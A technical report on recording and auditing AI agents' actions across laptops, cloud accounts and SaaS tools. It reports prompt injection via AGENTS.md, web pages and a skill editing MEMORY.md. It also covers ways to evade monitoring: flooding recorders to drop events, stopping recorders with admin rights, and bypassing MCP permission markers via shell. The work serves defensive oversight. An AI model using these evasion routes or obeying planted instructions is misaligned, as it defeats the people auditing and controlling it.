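### AgentLoupe and the nightly job

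Ancestry and timing don't help trace work to an agent when the work happens after the agent exits. Suppose a developer asks an agent to post the number of failed software builds to an internal dashboard every night. The agent writes a short script, report.sh, adds a line to the computer's schedule and exits. At 2 a.m., cron, the Linux program that runs scheduled jobs, starts the script. The script does not descend from the agent, so AgentSight's filter would leave it out, and the delay is far longer than half a second.

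Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, replace the inference with labels that files, processes and sockets carry. (A socket is a program's end of a network connection.) AgentLoupe would handle the nightly job as follows:

1. It reads the developer's request at the encryption library, recognises it as a prompt and gives it a number, say 41. The agent's process now carries label 41.
2. The agent starts a shell, which inherits the label.
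3. The shell writes report.sh and the schedule file, and AgentLoupe attaches label 41 to both.
4. The agent exits, but the files keep their labels.
5. At 2 a.m., cron opens the schedule file and starts a new shell to run report.sh. A process that opens or runs a labelled file takes on its label, so the new shell carries label 41.
6. The shell connects to the dashboard, and the socket gets label 41 too.

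An analyst who searches for label 41 will find both the nightly connection and the developer's original request. Each new prompt gets a new label. If the agent has already read a file with an older label, AgentLoupe links the two labels but keeps their events separate.

In tests with Claude Code, AgentLoupe slowed three coding tasks by 4.5%, 8.0% and 7.7%, averaged over five runs each. Without the labels, the first two slowdowns fell to 1.7% and 3.1%, and the third task showed no slowdown. The labels therefore cause most of the slowdown.

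There is less evidence that the labels are correct. Bao and colleagues present two case studies of attacks. In one, a scheduled job gave an attacker remote control of the machine, and the labels led back through 165 log entries to the request that created the job. In the other, one agent session wrote a harmful instruction into AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for agents, and a later session carried it out. The label on the file connected the two sessions.

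Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how often AgentLoupe attaches a wrong label or misses a right one. They also leave a direct comparison with AgentSight on such cases to future work. They argue convincingly that AgentSight cannot follow these attacks, but they infer this from its design rather than from a test.

A label can be wrong because it records contact, which doesn't prove cause. In the nightly example, cron opens a schedule file that the agent has changed. If cron keeps label 41 afterwards, other jobs it starts might inherit the label, including jobs a person wrote. AgentLoupe has some protections against this spread, such as expiring labels, but nobody has measured how well they work.

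The recorder loses labels when data moves by a route it does not follow. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that marks the files and processes an agent has influenced. The system reproduced the expected chain of events in all 120 repetitions of one prepared scenario, in which an unrelated program read a file that the agent had written and renamed. But it cannot follow memory-mapped files, which a program edits as if they were part of its own memory, or a newer Linux method of reading and writing files asynchronously.

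Agent-Warden also keeps its marks in memory, so they disappear when the computer restarts or runs very short of memory. If the developer's laptop restarted at midnight, the 2 a.m. job would have no mark. AgentLoupe keeps its labels in the kernel's memory, so they would presumably disappear too.

### Are kernel records complete and out of reach?

Makers of kernel-level recorders make strong claims about them. Help Net Security reports that a rogue agent cannot tamper with the record Sysdig's product keeps, and Sysdig argues for observing agents at a level the agents cannot influence. Zheng and colleagues write that kernel-level monitoring observes every system action.

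These claims are partly right. An agent with ordinary rights must go through the kernel to open a file, and it cannot change what the kernel detects. But it can interfere with events as they pass from the kernel to the log.

The kernel puts events into a buffer of limited size, and a separate program empties it. If events arrive too fast, the recorder has to drop some or slow the computer down. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* that an attacker needs no special rights to exploit this. They flooded one website on a server with requests, which generated a huge number of system calls, and then broke into a second website on the same server. They counted an attack as successful if the recorder had no trace of the connection used to control the second site.

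| Recorder | Successful attacks out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Sysdig's open-source tool | 120 |
| Linux Audit | 120 |
| LTTng | 107 |
| NoDrop, the team's own design | 0 |

Giving each website its own limit on processor use barely helped. Recorders that kept every event had the opposite problem and slowed other applications by as much as 59% on average. NoDrop avoids both problems by using each program's own processing time to record its events, so a flood of events slows mainly the program that causes it. However, according to *No Provenance Left Behind* (Mao, Ujcich and Ma, 2025), NoDrop needs an old version of Linux and particular Intel hardware.

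Mao and colleagues measured what share of events Sysdig's tool lost under different workloads with the default Linux scheduler, which decides when each program runs. The tool lost 39% of events when many processes searched a system folder at once, 5.9% in a web-server test, and none while a large program was being compiled. The folder search made about 1.1 million system calls a second, far more than a single search by an agent is likely to make. In a separate demonstration, though, five parallel searches were enough to keep the theft of a folder out of the record. Coding agents search folders often, so an agent that ran several searches in parallel might accidentally cause some of its own actions to go unrecorded.

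Mao and colleagues trained a scheduler, Venus, to give the recorder enough processing time. They observed no lost records with it, but they offer no formal guarantee. In the two heaviest tests with Sysdig's tool, work took 49% longer on average with Venus than with the default scheduler.

This research also applies to AgentSpy, which gets its main record from Linux Audit. Bühler and colleagues call that record complete for program starts, file accesses and connections. AgentSpy lowers the risk of overload by recording only the agent's processes and leaving out very frequent calls, such as reads from a file that is already open. As a result, the record can show that a program opened a file but not how much of the file it read.

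Sysdig's tool and Linux Audit let a program continue whether or not its events reach the log, so they do not meet the completeness condition, which requires each effect to wait until it has been recorded. Such a recorder should at least count the events it drops, so that an analyst can report that the agent's behaviour during the affected period is unknown and not mistake missing events for good behaviour.

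Reading prompts at the encryption library leaves other gaps. AgentLoupe captures at most about 128 KiB of each message and marks longer ones as truncated. Because harnesses send the whole conversation with every request, a long session can exceed this limit. AgentLoupe also supports only OpenSSL and BoringSSL, while programs written in Go, for example, usually use Go's own encryption code. The kernel would still record such a program's files and connections, but AgentLoupe would miss the prompt and have no new label to attach.

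All these recorders assume that the agent does not control the kernel, an assumption Cui and colleagues state explicitly. Agents usually run with their user's rights, and many developers are administrators of their own laptops. An agent that obtains administrator rights can stop the recorder or delete its files. If the laptop sends each record to another machine immediately, or stores it so that later changes are evident, the earlier records are safe, but the recorder may miss everything the agent does afterwards.

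A kernel record also covers only the machine it is made on, so it misses whatever a remote MCP server does. It misses agents that run elsewhere too, such as Claude Code, which can run sessions in the cloud. Anthropic notes that settings stored on employees' devices do not configure logging for those sessions.

Most of this evidence comes from Linux, often on servers, while most office laptops run Windows or macOS. EDR products have their own sensors for those systems, but the Linux research is a poor guide to how many events those sensors miss.

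### Offline devices, local models and browsers

Edge devices can remove one or more of the three records altogether:

| Situation | Harness log | Kernel record | Network gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline agent with a model on the device | Prompts, tool calls and results, stored locally | Programs, files and attempted connections, stored locally | Nothing |
| Online agent with a model on the device | Prompts, tool calls and results | Programs, files and connections | Only the connections that tools make |
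| Agent inside a browser | Pages, clicks and typed text, if the browser exports them | The browser's connections and the files it opens or saves | Sites visited, and page contents only if it decrypts them |
| Agent that a user starts from a phone and the vendor runs in its cloud | Whatever the vendor exports | Nothing about the agent's actions | A connection to the vendor, if the phone uses the company's network |

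A device can log agent activity while offline if it stores the records itself. Agent Beacon, an open-source logger from Asymptote Labs, does this with a collector on the device that gathers events from agents such as Claude Code and Codex and writes them to a local file. A company using it can also forward the records to its SIEM. Until the records leave the device, anyone who controls it, or any agent with write access to the file, can alter them.

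An agent without a network connection has to use a model on the device. Programs on the same machine often exchange text without encrypting it, so AgentSight and AgentLoupe, which read prompts at the encryption library, may miss the prompt. The harness log is then the only record of what the user asked. Even when the device is online, a gateway cannot detect from the traffic that a local model is running.

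Storage can run out quickly. In Mao and colleagues' tests, compiling a program produced about 15,000 file-related system calls a second. If each record took 200 bytes, that would be 3 MB a second, or nearly 11 GB an hour. To save space, a small device might keep only program starts, file changes and connections. Agent Beacon has settings that leave out prompts, command output and the text of code changes. The device should also note how many records it discarded and when, just as a kernel recorder should count dropped events.

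Processing power seems to be less of an obstacle. On an eight-core ARM edge computer, Agent-Warden slowed a test full of short programs and file operations by 3.5%.

A drifting clock does little harm when all the records come from one machine, because they share the same error, but it causes problems when an analyst compares records from different machines. If a laptop's clock is three seconds slow, a connection will appear in the gateway's log at least three seconds after the laptop's timestamp for the response that caused it, well outside a 500-millisecond window.

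Event numbers are only a partial guide to the order of events. Claude Code numbers its events from zero each time the program starts, so a session that a user resumes can contain the same number twice. Anthropic advises sorting by time first and by number only when times are equal, but that gives the wrong order if the device sets its clock back during the session. Shared identifiers are a better way to match records from different machines because they don't require comparing clocks. When its tracing feature is on, Claude Code can pass an identifier to the commands it runs and to remote MCP servers. The company can then match the records if the other programs log the identifier.

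Browser agents are especially hard to record from outside. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes an attack on Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, in which a hidden instruction on a web page sent the agent to the user's banking site to extract login details. An agent's click starts no new program, so the kernel records a running browser sending encrypted data to a bank, just as it does when the user pays a bill. On the device, only the software that runs the agent can record which page contained the instruction, what the agent clicked, and whether the agent or the user made a given click.

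That software may export very little. Cowork sessions started on the web or in the mobile app send only metadata, and the policy that adds content to desktop sessions does not add it to these. The bank also has a log, but Srikumar and Nguyen point out that the organisations holding different parts of an agent's record generally do not share them.

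## Recording agents in cloud accounts and SaaS applications

A company can install its own recorder on a laptop, but not on the machines behind a cloud provider's storage service or a SaaS vendor's application. There it has to rely on the provider's records. Ofer Maor, chief technology officer of the security vendor Mitiga, says in Help Net Security's *Mitiga unveils Agentic Runtime Security for cloud, SaaS, identity, and AI protection* that outside the customer's own workloads "the only signal is the audit trail the platform emits". After an incident on a laptop, investigators can fall back on a copy of its disk or memory, but they have no equivalent for a storage service.

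An agent with administrator rights can stop a recorder on the laptop it runs on, but it normally cannot reach the cloud or SaaS provider's logging system. It may still be able to change the settings that determine which records the company receives, so those settings need protection.

### CloudTrail's default record

CloudTrail is the logging service of AWS, Amazon's cloud platform. It records requests to AWS services as events. An event normally includes the operation, the time, the address the request came from and the identity whose credentials were used.

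Management events cover the set-up of an account, such as creating a server or changing a permission. Data events cover work on the contents, such as reading a file in S3, Amazon's storage service. CloudTrail automatically keeps 90 days of management events for every account. Data events are off by default. To collect them, a company has to pay for them and configure CloudTrail, usually by creating a "trail" that delivers events to the company's own storage.

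If the sales assistant writes its summary to S3, the write is a data event. A company that kept the default logging settings would have a record of someone creating the bucket, but not of the assistant putting customer data there or of anyone downloading it.

AWS also runs MCP servers that let agents use its services. CloudTrail can record each tool call to the main server, and AWS's sample event contains the tool's inputs, the response, the time taken and a session identifier. This is the closest a cloud log comes to a harness trace, although it leaves out the user's request to the agent. Matching these events to the harness trace takes some care because the tool names differ slightly. For example, the agent's software lists a tool as "aws___retrieve_skill", but CloudTrail records it as "retrieve_skill".

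The sample tool call is a data event. AWS says the calls that its managed MCP servers then make to other services are also data events. The wording suggests that this includes operations that would otherwise be management events. If so, a company that moves its agents to the managed servers could lose part of the record it gets by default. Turning on data event logging for those calls would restore it.

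Events in CloudTrail's log files are also out of order. An analyst looking for "read, then upload" has to sort them by time first.

### Assumed roles and source identity

In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on for a limited time. AWS issues temporary credentials for the session, and CloudTrail records the role and session name with each request.

An agent on a developer's laptop uses whichever credentials the developer puts in its configuration. AWS warns that developers often choose their own administrator role or one that their team shares. If the agent then deletes a file with an ordinary shell command, the logged event contains the developer's role and session name, just as it would if the developer had deleted it. AWS recommends separate, narrower roles for agents, with a tag that lets the security team list them, but this only helps if developers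 use those roles.

An agent that runs in the company's cloud account usually has its own role, so the log shows that the agent acted, but not who it acted for. AWS lets the company attach a source identity, a value that identifies that person, when a session begins. Nobody can change that value later in the session, even by taking on another role.

AWS's *Monitoring and observability* explains how this works in its FinOps Agent, a preview product that analyses cloud spending:

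1. An employee asks a question in the agent's web application. All employees share one role there, but the session carries the employee's own identifier as its source identity.
2. The agent takes on a second role and requests the spending data.
3. The event for that request contains the agent's role and the employee's identifier.

A search for the identifier finds every action the employee initiated, including the agent's calls to other services. This works only if an administrator has allowed the shared role to set a source identity.

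Source identity links an action to a person but not to the instruction that led to it. If an employee has three conversations open, the calls from all three carry the same value. CloudTrail doesn't record the conversation, the agent's reasoning or its tool calls, which AWS keeps in a separate journal. The identifier also doesn't show whether the employee intended the action. If an attacker hides an instruction in a document and the agent follows it, the event still carries the identifier of the employee who asked an innocent question.

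### AWS's two markers for MCP calls

AWS's managed MCP servers add two condition keys to the requests they pass on. Condition keys are pieces of context that AWS's permission system can check before it allows a request. The key aws:ViaAWSMCPService is true if the request came through any managed MCP server, and aws:CalledViaAWSMCP contains the server's name, such as "eks-mcp.amazonaws.com". A company can therefore write a rule that lets a developer delete files but blocks the same deletion when it comes through a managed MCP server.

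In CloudTrail, the server's name appears in three fields of the resulting event, including the source address field. This makes these calls easy to find, but the name replaces the laptop's address, so an analyst who needs that address has to find the event for the original tool call.

The markers depend on the agent's route to AWS:

| Route | Marker | Who sets it | Where it appears in CloudTrail |
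|---|---|---|---|
| AWS-managed MCP server | The two condition keys | AWS | The server's name is in each resulting event |
| MCP server that the company runs | Session tags, if its code adds them | The company's server | In the event that opens the session |
| Shell command or script | None | Nobody | Nowhere |

The last row is a serious gap for coding agents. An agent that cannot delete a file through the managed server can run AWS's command-line tool and delete it with the developer's credentials. That request carries neither marker, so the rule does not apply and, in Anderson's terms, the check is not always invoked. AWS acknowledges this and recommends limiting the role's permissions, which apply however the request is made, and removing shell access from agents that don't need it.

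A request with the markers came through a managed server, because AWS adds them itself and callers cannot forge them. Missing markers don't rule out an agent, since the request could have come from an agent with a shell as well as from a person or an ordinary program.

MCP servers that a company runs itself do not add the markers, even if the software came from AWS. Their code can instead request a session with tags, such as "AccessType: AI", that permission rules can check. CloudTrail records the tags when the session opens, and analysts then use the session's name to find later calls. The sample code in AWS's guidance gives every session the same name, so parallel sessions would be hard to tell apart by name, but CloudTrail also records the identifier of the temporary access key, which would distinguish them. Anyone who can change the server's code can remove the tags.

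### When one service calls another

One request often leads to others. For example, if an agent runs a query in Athena, a service that searches files in S3, Athena has to read those files.

According to AWS, the managed MCP server adds the markers to the user's request and forwards it to the first service. AWS's *Forward access sessions* (2025) explains that when a service makes a further request on a caller's behalf, it passes on the caller's identity, permissions and session attributes. An event for the S3 read can therefore still be linked to the person or role that started the query.

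The MCP markers are less certain to survive this second step, because they describe how a request arrived and not the session it belongs to. AWS says that whether each global condition key is available depends on the circumstances of the request. It also tells customers to check which services support the MCP keys in resource control policies, a kind of organisation-wide rule. According to AWS, an older key, aws:CalledVia, contains an ordered list of the services that acted with the caller's credentials, so a rule can at least identify the services in between. A company that depends on the MCP markers beyond the first service should test them with a harmless query and a rule that ought to block it.

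In some chains, the later events don't identify the original caller. Lambda, a service that runs small programs on request, gives each program its own role. If an agent starts a Lambda program that reads customer files, the events for those reads contain the program's role, but normally not the agent's role or the employee's identifier. An agent with permission to create and start such programs can therefore act under a different role. To trace the reads to the agent, the analyst needs the data event that records the agent starting the program.

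### Azure and Google Cloud

The other two large cloud platforms divide their records similarly. Microsoft Azure automatically logs management operations, but customers have to set up collection of resource logs, which cover operations such as reading a stored file. Google Cloud always logs administrative changes, but its data access logs are off by default for most services. The main exception is BigQuery, its data warehouse.

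The three platforms handle identity somewhat differently. When one Google Cloud account acts through another, the log can include the chain of delegation. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives agents their own identities, which separates them from employees more clearly than a shared role does. On all three platforms, an agent that uses a person's credentials can still look like that person.

### Claude Cowork's records in 2026

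A SaaS vendor controls even more, because it decides which activities it records. During 2026, Anthropic greatly changed which activities it records in Cowork, its agent for office work.

In late March, according to an archived copy of Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* (2026), Cowork activity did not appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, which customers use to retrieve records for security and legal reviews. Conversation histories were stored on employees' computers, and administrators could not export them centrally. The only central record was telemetry, which customers could export through OpenTelemetry, a common format for such data. Anthropic warned that the telemetry did not replace audit logging and advised companies that needed an audit trail not to use Cowork for regulated work.

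Syracuse University disabled Cowork for everyone in its organisation, and in *Claude Cowork* it calls the missing audit coverage "the most critical concern".

The launch dates below come from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), and the dates for transcripts from Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 12 January | Cowork launches as a preview for Macs |
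| 9 April | Cowork becomes generally available on Macs and Windows |
| 3 August | Transcripts of Cowork sessions in the cloud become available in beta |
| 11 August | Transcripts of Cowork and Claude Code sessions on users' machines follow, also in beta |
| 26 August | Both kinds leave beta, and add-ins for Excel, Word, PowerPoint and Outlook join in beta |
| 18 September | The Chrome extension joins in beta |
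| 24 September | The four Office add-ins leave beta |

Cowork had been generally available for almost four months before security teams could retrieve a transcript from Anthropic. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), a vendor's guide last updated in September, reports that the older audit log, when exported, still contained no Cowork events.

The transcripts are available only on the Enterprise plan. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* lists the sessions that remain excluded:

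- Claude Code sessions that use an API key from Anthropic's developer console, or that reach the model through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry.
- Claude Code sessions that run in the cloud, including scheduled ones.
- Local sessions under an agreement that Anthropic will retain no data.
- Local sessions from products other than Cowork and Claude Code, if the organisation has turned on Anthropic's settings for US health-data law.

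Under the first exclusion, a developer who signs in to Claude Code with a company account stops producing transcripts after switching to an API key, even on the same laptop. A security team that watches only the transcripts could mistake the switch for a drop in activity. Claude Code's own telemetry can cover some of these sessions if the company has set it up.

### Evidence in a session transcript

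For a session on a user's machine, Anthropic builds the transcript from the requests that reach its servers. This requires no extra software on the machine, and an agent cannot later edit the transcript by changing files there. The transcript includes prompts, responses, tool calls and the text of tool results, but not the model's reasoning, its standing instructions, its tool definitions or images. By default, the service cuts each tool input and each text entry in a result to 10,000 bytes, but a customer can request up to about 1 MiB. Claude Code's telemetry keeps only 512 characters per value.

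Anthropic warns that a local transcript covers only the requests to Claude and its replies, "not what occurred on the device". In the earlier case of the stolen SSH keys, the transcript would include the command that ran sync_cache.sh and the reported success, but not the upload inside the script. The company still needs a kernel record to see that upload.

Local Cowork sessions run code in a virtual machine. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* describes a beta feature that lets a company run its EDR sensor inside that machine. The feature does not cover sessions in Anthropic's cloud. For those, the company has the transcript, any telemetry it exports, and the logs of outside services that the agent used.

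When a Claude Code agent needs access to a customer's own AWS or Google Cloud account, it can exchange an identity token for short-lived credentials. Anthropic records an event for each exchange, which an investigator can use to link a session at Anthropic to a session in the cloud account, although many cloud requests may follow from one exchange.

### Records that begin when someone switches them on

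Anthropic's activity feed lists events such as logins, file uploads and changes to settings. Anthropic records most events in the feed, as well as local sessions, only while the customer's Compliance API is on. In a training course, Anthropic tells administrators to turn on recording before employees get access, because nobody can recover the missing records later.

The Compliance API's transcripts of local sessions, data events in CloudTrail and telemetry from Cowork all begin only after someone turns them on. Suppose a company turns on the Compliance API on 1 October and later learns that an agent leaked a file during a local session in September. Anthropic's service will have no transcript of that session if it ended before 1 October. If the session was still running, its transcript will begin partway through and may lack the instruction that caused the leak.

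According to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*, the activity feed records when somebody turns the API off or back on, so an analyst can find the start and end of a gap. An alert when somebody turns the API off would reveal an attempt to hide later activity.

Transcripts can also become unavailable. Local transcripts last six years by default, or for whatever period the organisation has set for conversations. If the organisation shortens that period, the service immediately stops returning older messages, and lengthening it later does not restore expired ones. Users can delete their Cowork sessions in the cloud, after which the API no longer returns them. An organisation that may need the transcripts as evidence should copy them to its own storage while they are available.

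### Missing entries and Microsoft 365 Copilot

An analyst who cannot retrieve a transcript may not know why. For a local session, Anthropic's service returns the same "not found" response in four situations: the session never existed, it belongs to an organisation that the customer's key doesn't cover, Anthropic agreed to retain no data for it, or it has expired. The right verdict on the agent's behaviour is then "?", which Bollig's monitors give when the observations are consistent with both a violation and no violation.

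Anthropic labels many of the gaps in a transcript. One label marks a response that was cut off because the user's software closed the connection, and another marks a message that is too large. A third marks past messages that the user's software supplied and Anthropic could not match to a response it had recorded, so nobody has verified who wrote them. The label "not_captured" is less informative because it also covers content that Anthropic stored but withholds under its data policies, though it still shows an analyst that something is missing.

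Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office applications, relies on a shared audit log. According to Microsoft, events for its agent Copilot Cowork (a separate product from Anthropic's Cowork) include when and how someone used it. They can also include the Microsoft service involved, references to the files it accessed and their sensitivity labels. These details are more useful than a general record of Copilot use for checking whether the assistant opened a particular file, such as a redundancy list.

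An audit log is useful only if the entries are there. In August 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, reported that Copilot could summarise a file without leaving the expected record of access. Microsoft fixed the fault that month. Korman also wrote that Microsoft did not plan to notify customers.

The repair could only help with later events. A company that searched its log that spring for everyone who had used a confidential file might have received an incomplete list, with no sign that an entry was missing.

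Customers cannot inspect the vendor's code, but they can test whether the log is complete. A security team could have the assistant perform 300 known actions and check that each one leaves an entry. If none is missing, the team can be 95% confident that the rate of missing entries is below about 1%, by the same calculation as for the redaction tool. The result applies only to the kinds of action tested, and the team has to repeat the test as the vendor changes the product.

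### An agent inside Slack

Claude Tag puts an agent inside Slack. Employees mention Claude in a channel to give it a task, which it carries out in Anthropic's cloud or on machines the customer provides. According to Harmonic Security's guide, the agent uses its own service accounts in channels, and its access depends on the channel, not on the person asking.

Attribution is therefore harder than with an assistant that serves one employee. Suppose one person in a sales channel asks the agent for a summary of the renewal accounts, and another adds, "Send it to the client too." The mail system's log contains the agent's service account and the client's address, but not the name of either employee.

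The transcript may fill the gap. For a session that belongs to an agent, Anthropic provides a field for the person who started it, but this field can be empty in Claude Tag sessions. A separate field on each user message identifies the sender when Anthropic can determine it. In the example, the sender field matters more because one person started the task and another asked for the email.

Harmonic Security reported in its September guide that the Compliance API did not include Claude Tag. Anthropic's main page on transcripts now includes it, but the company's FAQ still limits cloud transcripts to Cowork. A customer can check by running a short test session and trying to retrieve its transcript.

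Anthropic deletes Claude Tag transcripts when someone deletes the Slack channel, removes it from Claude Tag or disconnects the workspace. An administrator who deletes old channels could unintentionally destroy the evidence of what an agent did in them.

A product's "audit log" may not cover its agent's work. Cursor's *Compliance and Monitoring* describes a log of sign-ins, memberships and settings changes for its coding product. Such a log can show who gave an agent access to a repository, but this one leaves out prompts, the agent's output and the code it generates. Cursor directs customers to hooks for recording development work.

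### Log delay and the speed of an agent

According to Help Net Security, Sysdig reported that an agent in a ransomware campaign diagnosed and fixed its failed login in 31 seconds. Many cloud and SaaS records take longer than that to arrive.

AWS has long said that CloudTrail delivers events in about five minutes on average, but it does not guarantee this. Microsoft says delivery typically takes 60 to 90 minutes for core Microsoft 365 services. Anthropic says that activity events are available within one minute and that new local transcripts typically appear within minutes. It describes Cowork's telemetry as a real-time stream.

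| Record | Usual delay | How many 31-second repairs would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Cowork telemetry | Close to none | None |
| Anthropic's activity feed | Up to 1 minute | About 2 |
| CloudTrail | About 5 minutes | About 10 |
| Anthropic's local transcripts | Minutes | Several |
| Microsoft 365 audit log, core services | 60–90 minutes | About 116–174 |

These are only the providers' delays. The SIEM still has to collect the record and run its rules, and an analyst has to read the alert. If the SIEM checks for new records every ten minutes, the wait for the next check alone can add as much as ten minutes.

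The 31 seconds come from one vendor's account of one case and measure how long the agent took to recover from an error, not how long it needed to steal or encrypt anything. Still, AWS warns that an agent can make thousands of requests in seconds, so an agent could easily finish a short task before its first CloudTrail event arrives. An alert based on that event can help limit a longer attack but cannot prevent the first theft.

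Preventing an action requires a check before it happens, such as an AWS permission rule that tests the MCP markers. Anthropic offers Enterprise customers a different kind of check, called inference hooks. Claude holds each prompt covered by the hooks until the customer's server allows or refuses it. This can keep confidential text from reaching the model, but it cannot undo a tool call that the agent has already made.

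Delay can also leave permanent gaps in a company's copy of the records. Suppose a collector requests recently active local sessions from Anthropic at 10:00 and again at 10:10. A session's only activity is at 9:59, but the record doesn't become available until 10:02. The first request is too early to find it. If the second covers only activity since 10:00, it misses the session too, and so will every later request. Anthropic advises having each request cover activity from a few minutes before the previous request, then removing duplicates. If the 10:10 request covered activity since 9:55, it would find the session.

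## What the record of one action must contain

Laptops, cloud accounts and SaaS applications each record only part of what an agent does. An investigator can answer questions about one action only if these records contain certain fields and there is a way to connect them.

Suppose Lena, who works in sales, asks the sales assistant to summarise the accounts due for renewal and email the summary to her manager. A full record of the email would contain these fields:

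| Field | Example | Question that nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Person who asked | Lena, through her company login | Who started this? |
| Agent and model version | Sales assistant 4.2 and the exact model version | Did the behaviour begin with an update, and which other runs does it affect? |
| Chain of delegated authority | Lena → sales assistant → mail tool, for emails to colleagues only | Whose permission did the agent use, and did it cover this action? |
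| Tool call and arguments | "Send email", with recipients, text and attachment | What exactly did the agent try to do? |
| Data read beforehand | References to 38 customer records, with their sensitivity labels | Could the email contain customer data, and could something the agent read have steered it? |
| Policy version and verdict | Email policy 17: allow | Did a gate check the action, and under which rules? |
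| Approval | "Not needed", or the approver and the exact action approved | Did a person agree to this? |
| Effect confirmed by the target system | The mail service accepted message 88213 | Did the email leave? |
| Parent action | Lena's request, or an earlier attempt that a gate refused | What led to this action? |
| Time and sequence number | 10:00:31, entry 6 of the run | In what order did things happen, and is an entry missing? |

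The approval field should contain a hash of the text and recipients that the approver saw. If Lena's manager approves a draft and the agent then adds a recipient, an entry that contains only the word "approved" will seem to cover the new email too. The record also needs the policy version because rules change. If the company bans attachments on Tuesday, anyone who checks Monday's email with an attachment against the current rules will think the gate failed.

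The record must include confirmation from the target system, because the tool's own report can be wrong. If the connection breaks just after the mail service accepts a message, the tool reports an error and the agent may try again. If the retry succeeds, the harness trace contains one failure and one success, but the recipient has two emails, which the service's message numbers would reveal.

The parent action matters most after a refusal. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose first email fails a policy check. The agent changes the text, and a person approves the second version. An auditor who sees only the successful email cannot tell whether it was routine or a way around the check, so refused actions need entries too.

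An agent's "version" includes the files that influence its behaviour in later sessions, as well as its program and model. In the skills marketplace of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, Nian and colleagues found a skill that told the agent to edit one such file, MEMORY.md. Two runs of the same program and model can therefore follow different instructions, so the record should include a hash of these files.

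### How a missing field makes a rule uncheckable

According to Nian and colleagues, an auditor needs evidence of five things to reach a defensible verdict:

- what the agent did
- the context, including retries, fallbacks and approvals
- whether the action complied with a stated policy
- who or what was responsible
- whether the record is protected against later changes

They propose measures for each. The measures for the first are coverage, the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and fidelity, the average share of the necessary fields that the log contains for the logged actions. Suppose the assistant takes four relevant actions, and the log records three of them, each with two of the five fields an auditor needs. Coverage is 75% and fidelity is 40%. A log that records only "the email tool ran" each time has full coverage but is nearly useless for reconstructing events.

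Their main formal result is that if any one field a policy needs is missing from every relevant entry, the verdict is ⊥, meaning that the record is not enough to determine whether the agent complied. This verdict is equivalent to the "?" in Bollig's monitors. For example, a company could log a million emails and still be unable to check the rule "emails to outside addresses need a manager's approval" if the log has no approval field.

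Nian and colleagues acknowledge that this result is not deep, and it follows almost directly from their definition of a decidable policy. The definition is also a little too strict for practical use. For example, an email sent only to Lena's manager complies with the rule whatever the approval field would have contained. A missing field therefore prevents a decision only in the cases that depend on it, though these are likely to include the ones under investigation.

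A blank approval field creates a related problem, because it can mean that no approval took place or that nobody recorded one. Nian and colleagues suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase of a run. The table above uses "not needed" for a similar purpose.

They support their case with three experiments, all using their own tools. In the first, they scanned the code of six open-source agent projects and reported 617 security findings, of which the tool rated 269 critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. This is only indirect evidence about logging, since the scan looked for security flaws, not missing fields. The count may also include many false positives. When the team scanned OpenClaw with a later version of the tool, automatic sorting marked 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives.

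The second experiment tested Aegis, a gate that checks each tool call and writes a signed record of it. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and had a false-positive rate of 1.2% on 500 harmless calls. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to a call, and 99% of calls took at most 23.1 milliseconds longer. Since a model usually takes at least a second to respond, detailed records need not slow an agent noticeably. But Aegis records only the immediate caller and the session, not the full chain of delegation.

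The third experiment, which dealt with missing logs, is discussed below. The framework is a useful checklist, but its value in real investigations is untested because Nian and colleagues have not yet fully audited a deployed system.

### One identifier across laptop, SaaS and cloud

No single system can fill in every field for Lena's email, so an analyst has to join several records. The simplest way to join them is by a shared trace identifier. When Lena makes her request, the harness generates a random value and sends it with every request to another system, and each system writes the value in its own log. Each event also gets its own number and the number of its parent event.

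With a shortened identifier, the joined record might look like this:

| Where | Event | Trace | Number | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Lena asks for a renewal summary for her manager | 7f3a | 1 | – |
| Laptop | The assistant calls the customer-records tool | 7f3a | 2 | 1 |
| SaaS application | Lena's account reads 38 records | 7f3a | 3 | 2 |
| Laptop | The assistant calls the storage tool | 7f3a | 4 | 1 |
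| Cloud storage | The assistant's role writes summary.txt | 7f3a | 5 | 4 |
| Laptop | The assistant calls the email tool | 7f3a | 6 | 1 |
| Mail service | Lena's account sends the file to her manager and an outside address | 7f3a | 7 | 6 |

Suppose the outside address in event 7 raises an alert. The analyst follows the parent numbers back to event 6 and then to event 1, and finds that Lena named only her manager. A search for 7f3a also returns the 38 records the assistant read, which the analyst can check for a planted instruction.

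Suppose the identifier and the links that depend on it are missing, and the harness log omits tool arguments, as Claude Code's does by default. At the time of the email, Lena was also looking up customers herself, and in a second conversation she had asked the assistant to send a guest list to an outside events agency.

| Conclusion | With the identifier | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant sent the email | Its parent is a tool call | Lena's account sent it, so Lena may have done so herself |
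| The email came from the renewal task | The email and the request share a trace | It could also have come from the guest-list task |
| The assistant read the 38 records for this task | The read is in the same trace | Lena or the other task may have read them |
| Lena did not ask for an outside recipient | The request in this trace names only her manager | One of her two requests did call for an outside recipient |

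The last row could mislead an analyst badly. Without the identifier, the leak looks like an email that Lena had authorised.

If k tasks run at once under the same account, and each reads one set of records and sends one email, there are k! ways to pair the reads with the emails, which is 2 for two tasks and 120 for five. Times, file names and recipients can rule out many of these pairings, and if only one task was running, the obvious match is probably correct. But the analyst is still estimating how likely a match is, whereas a task identifier recorded with each action would show which read and email belong together.

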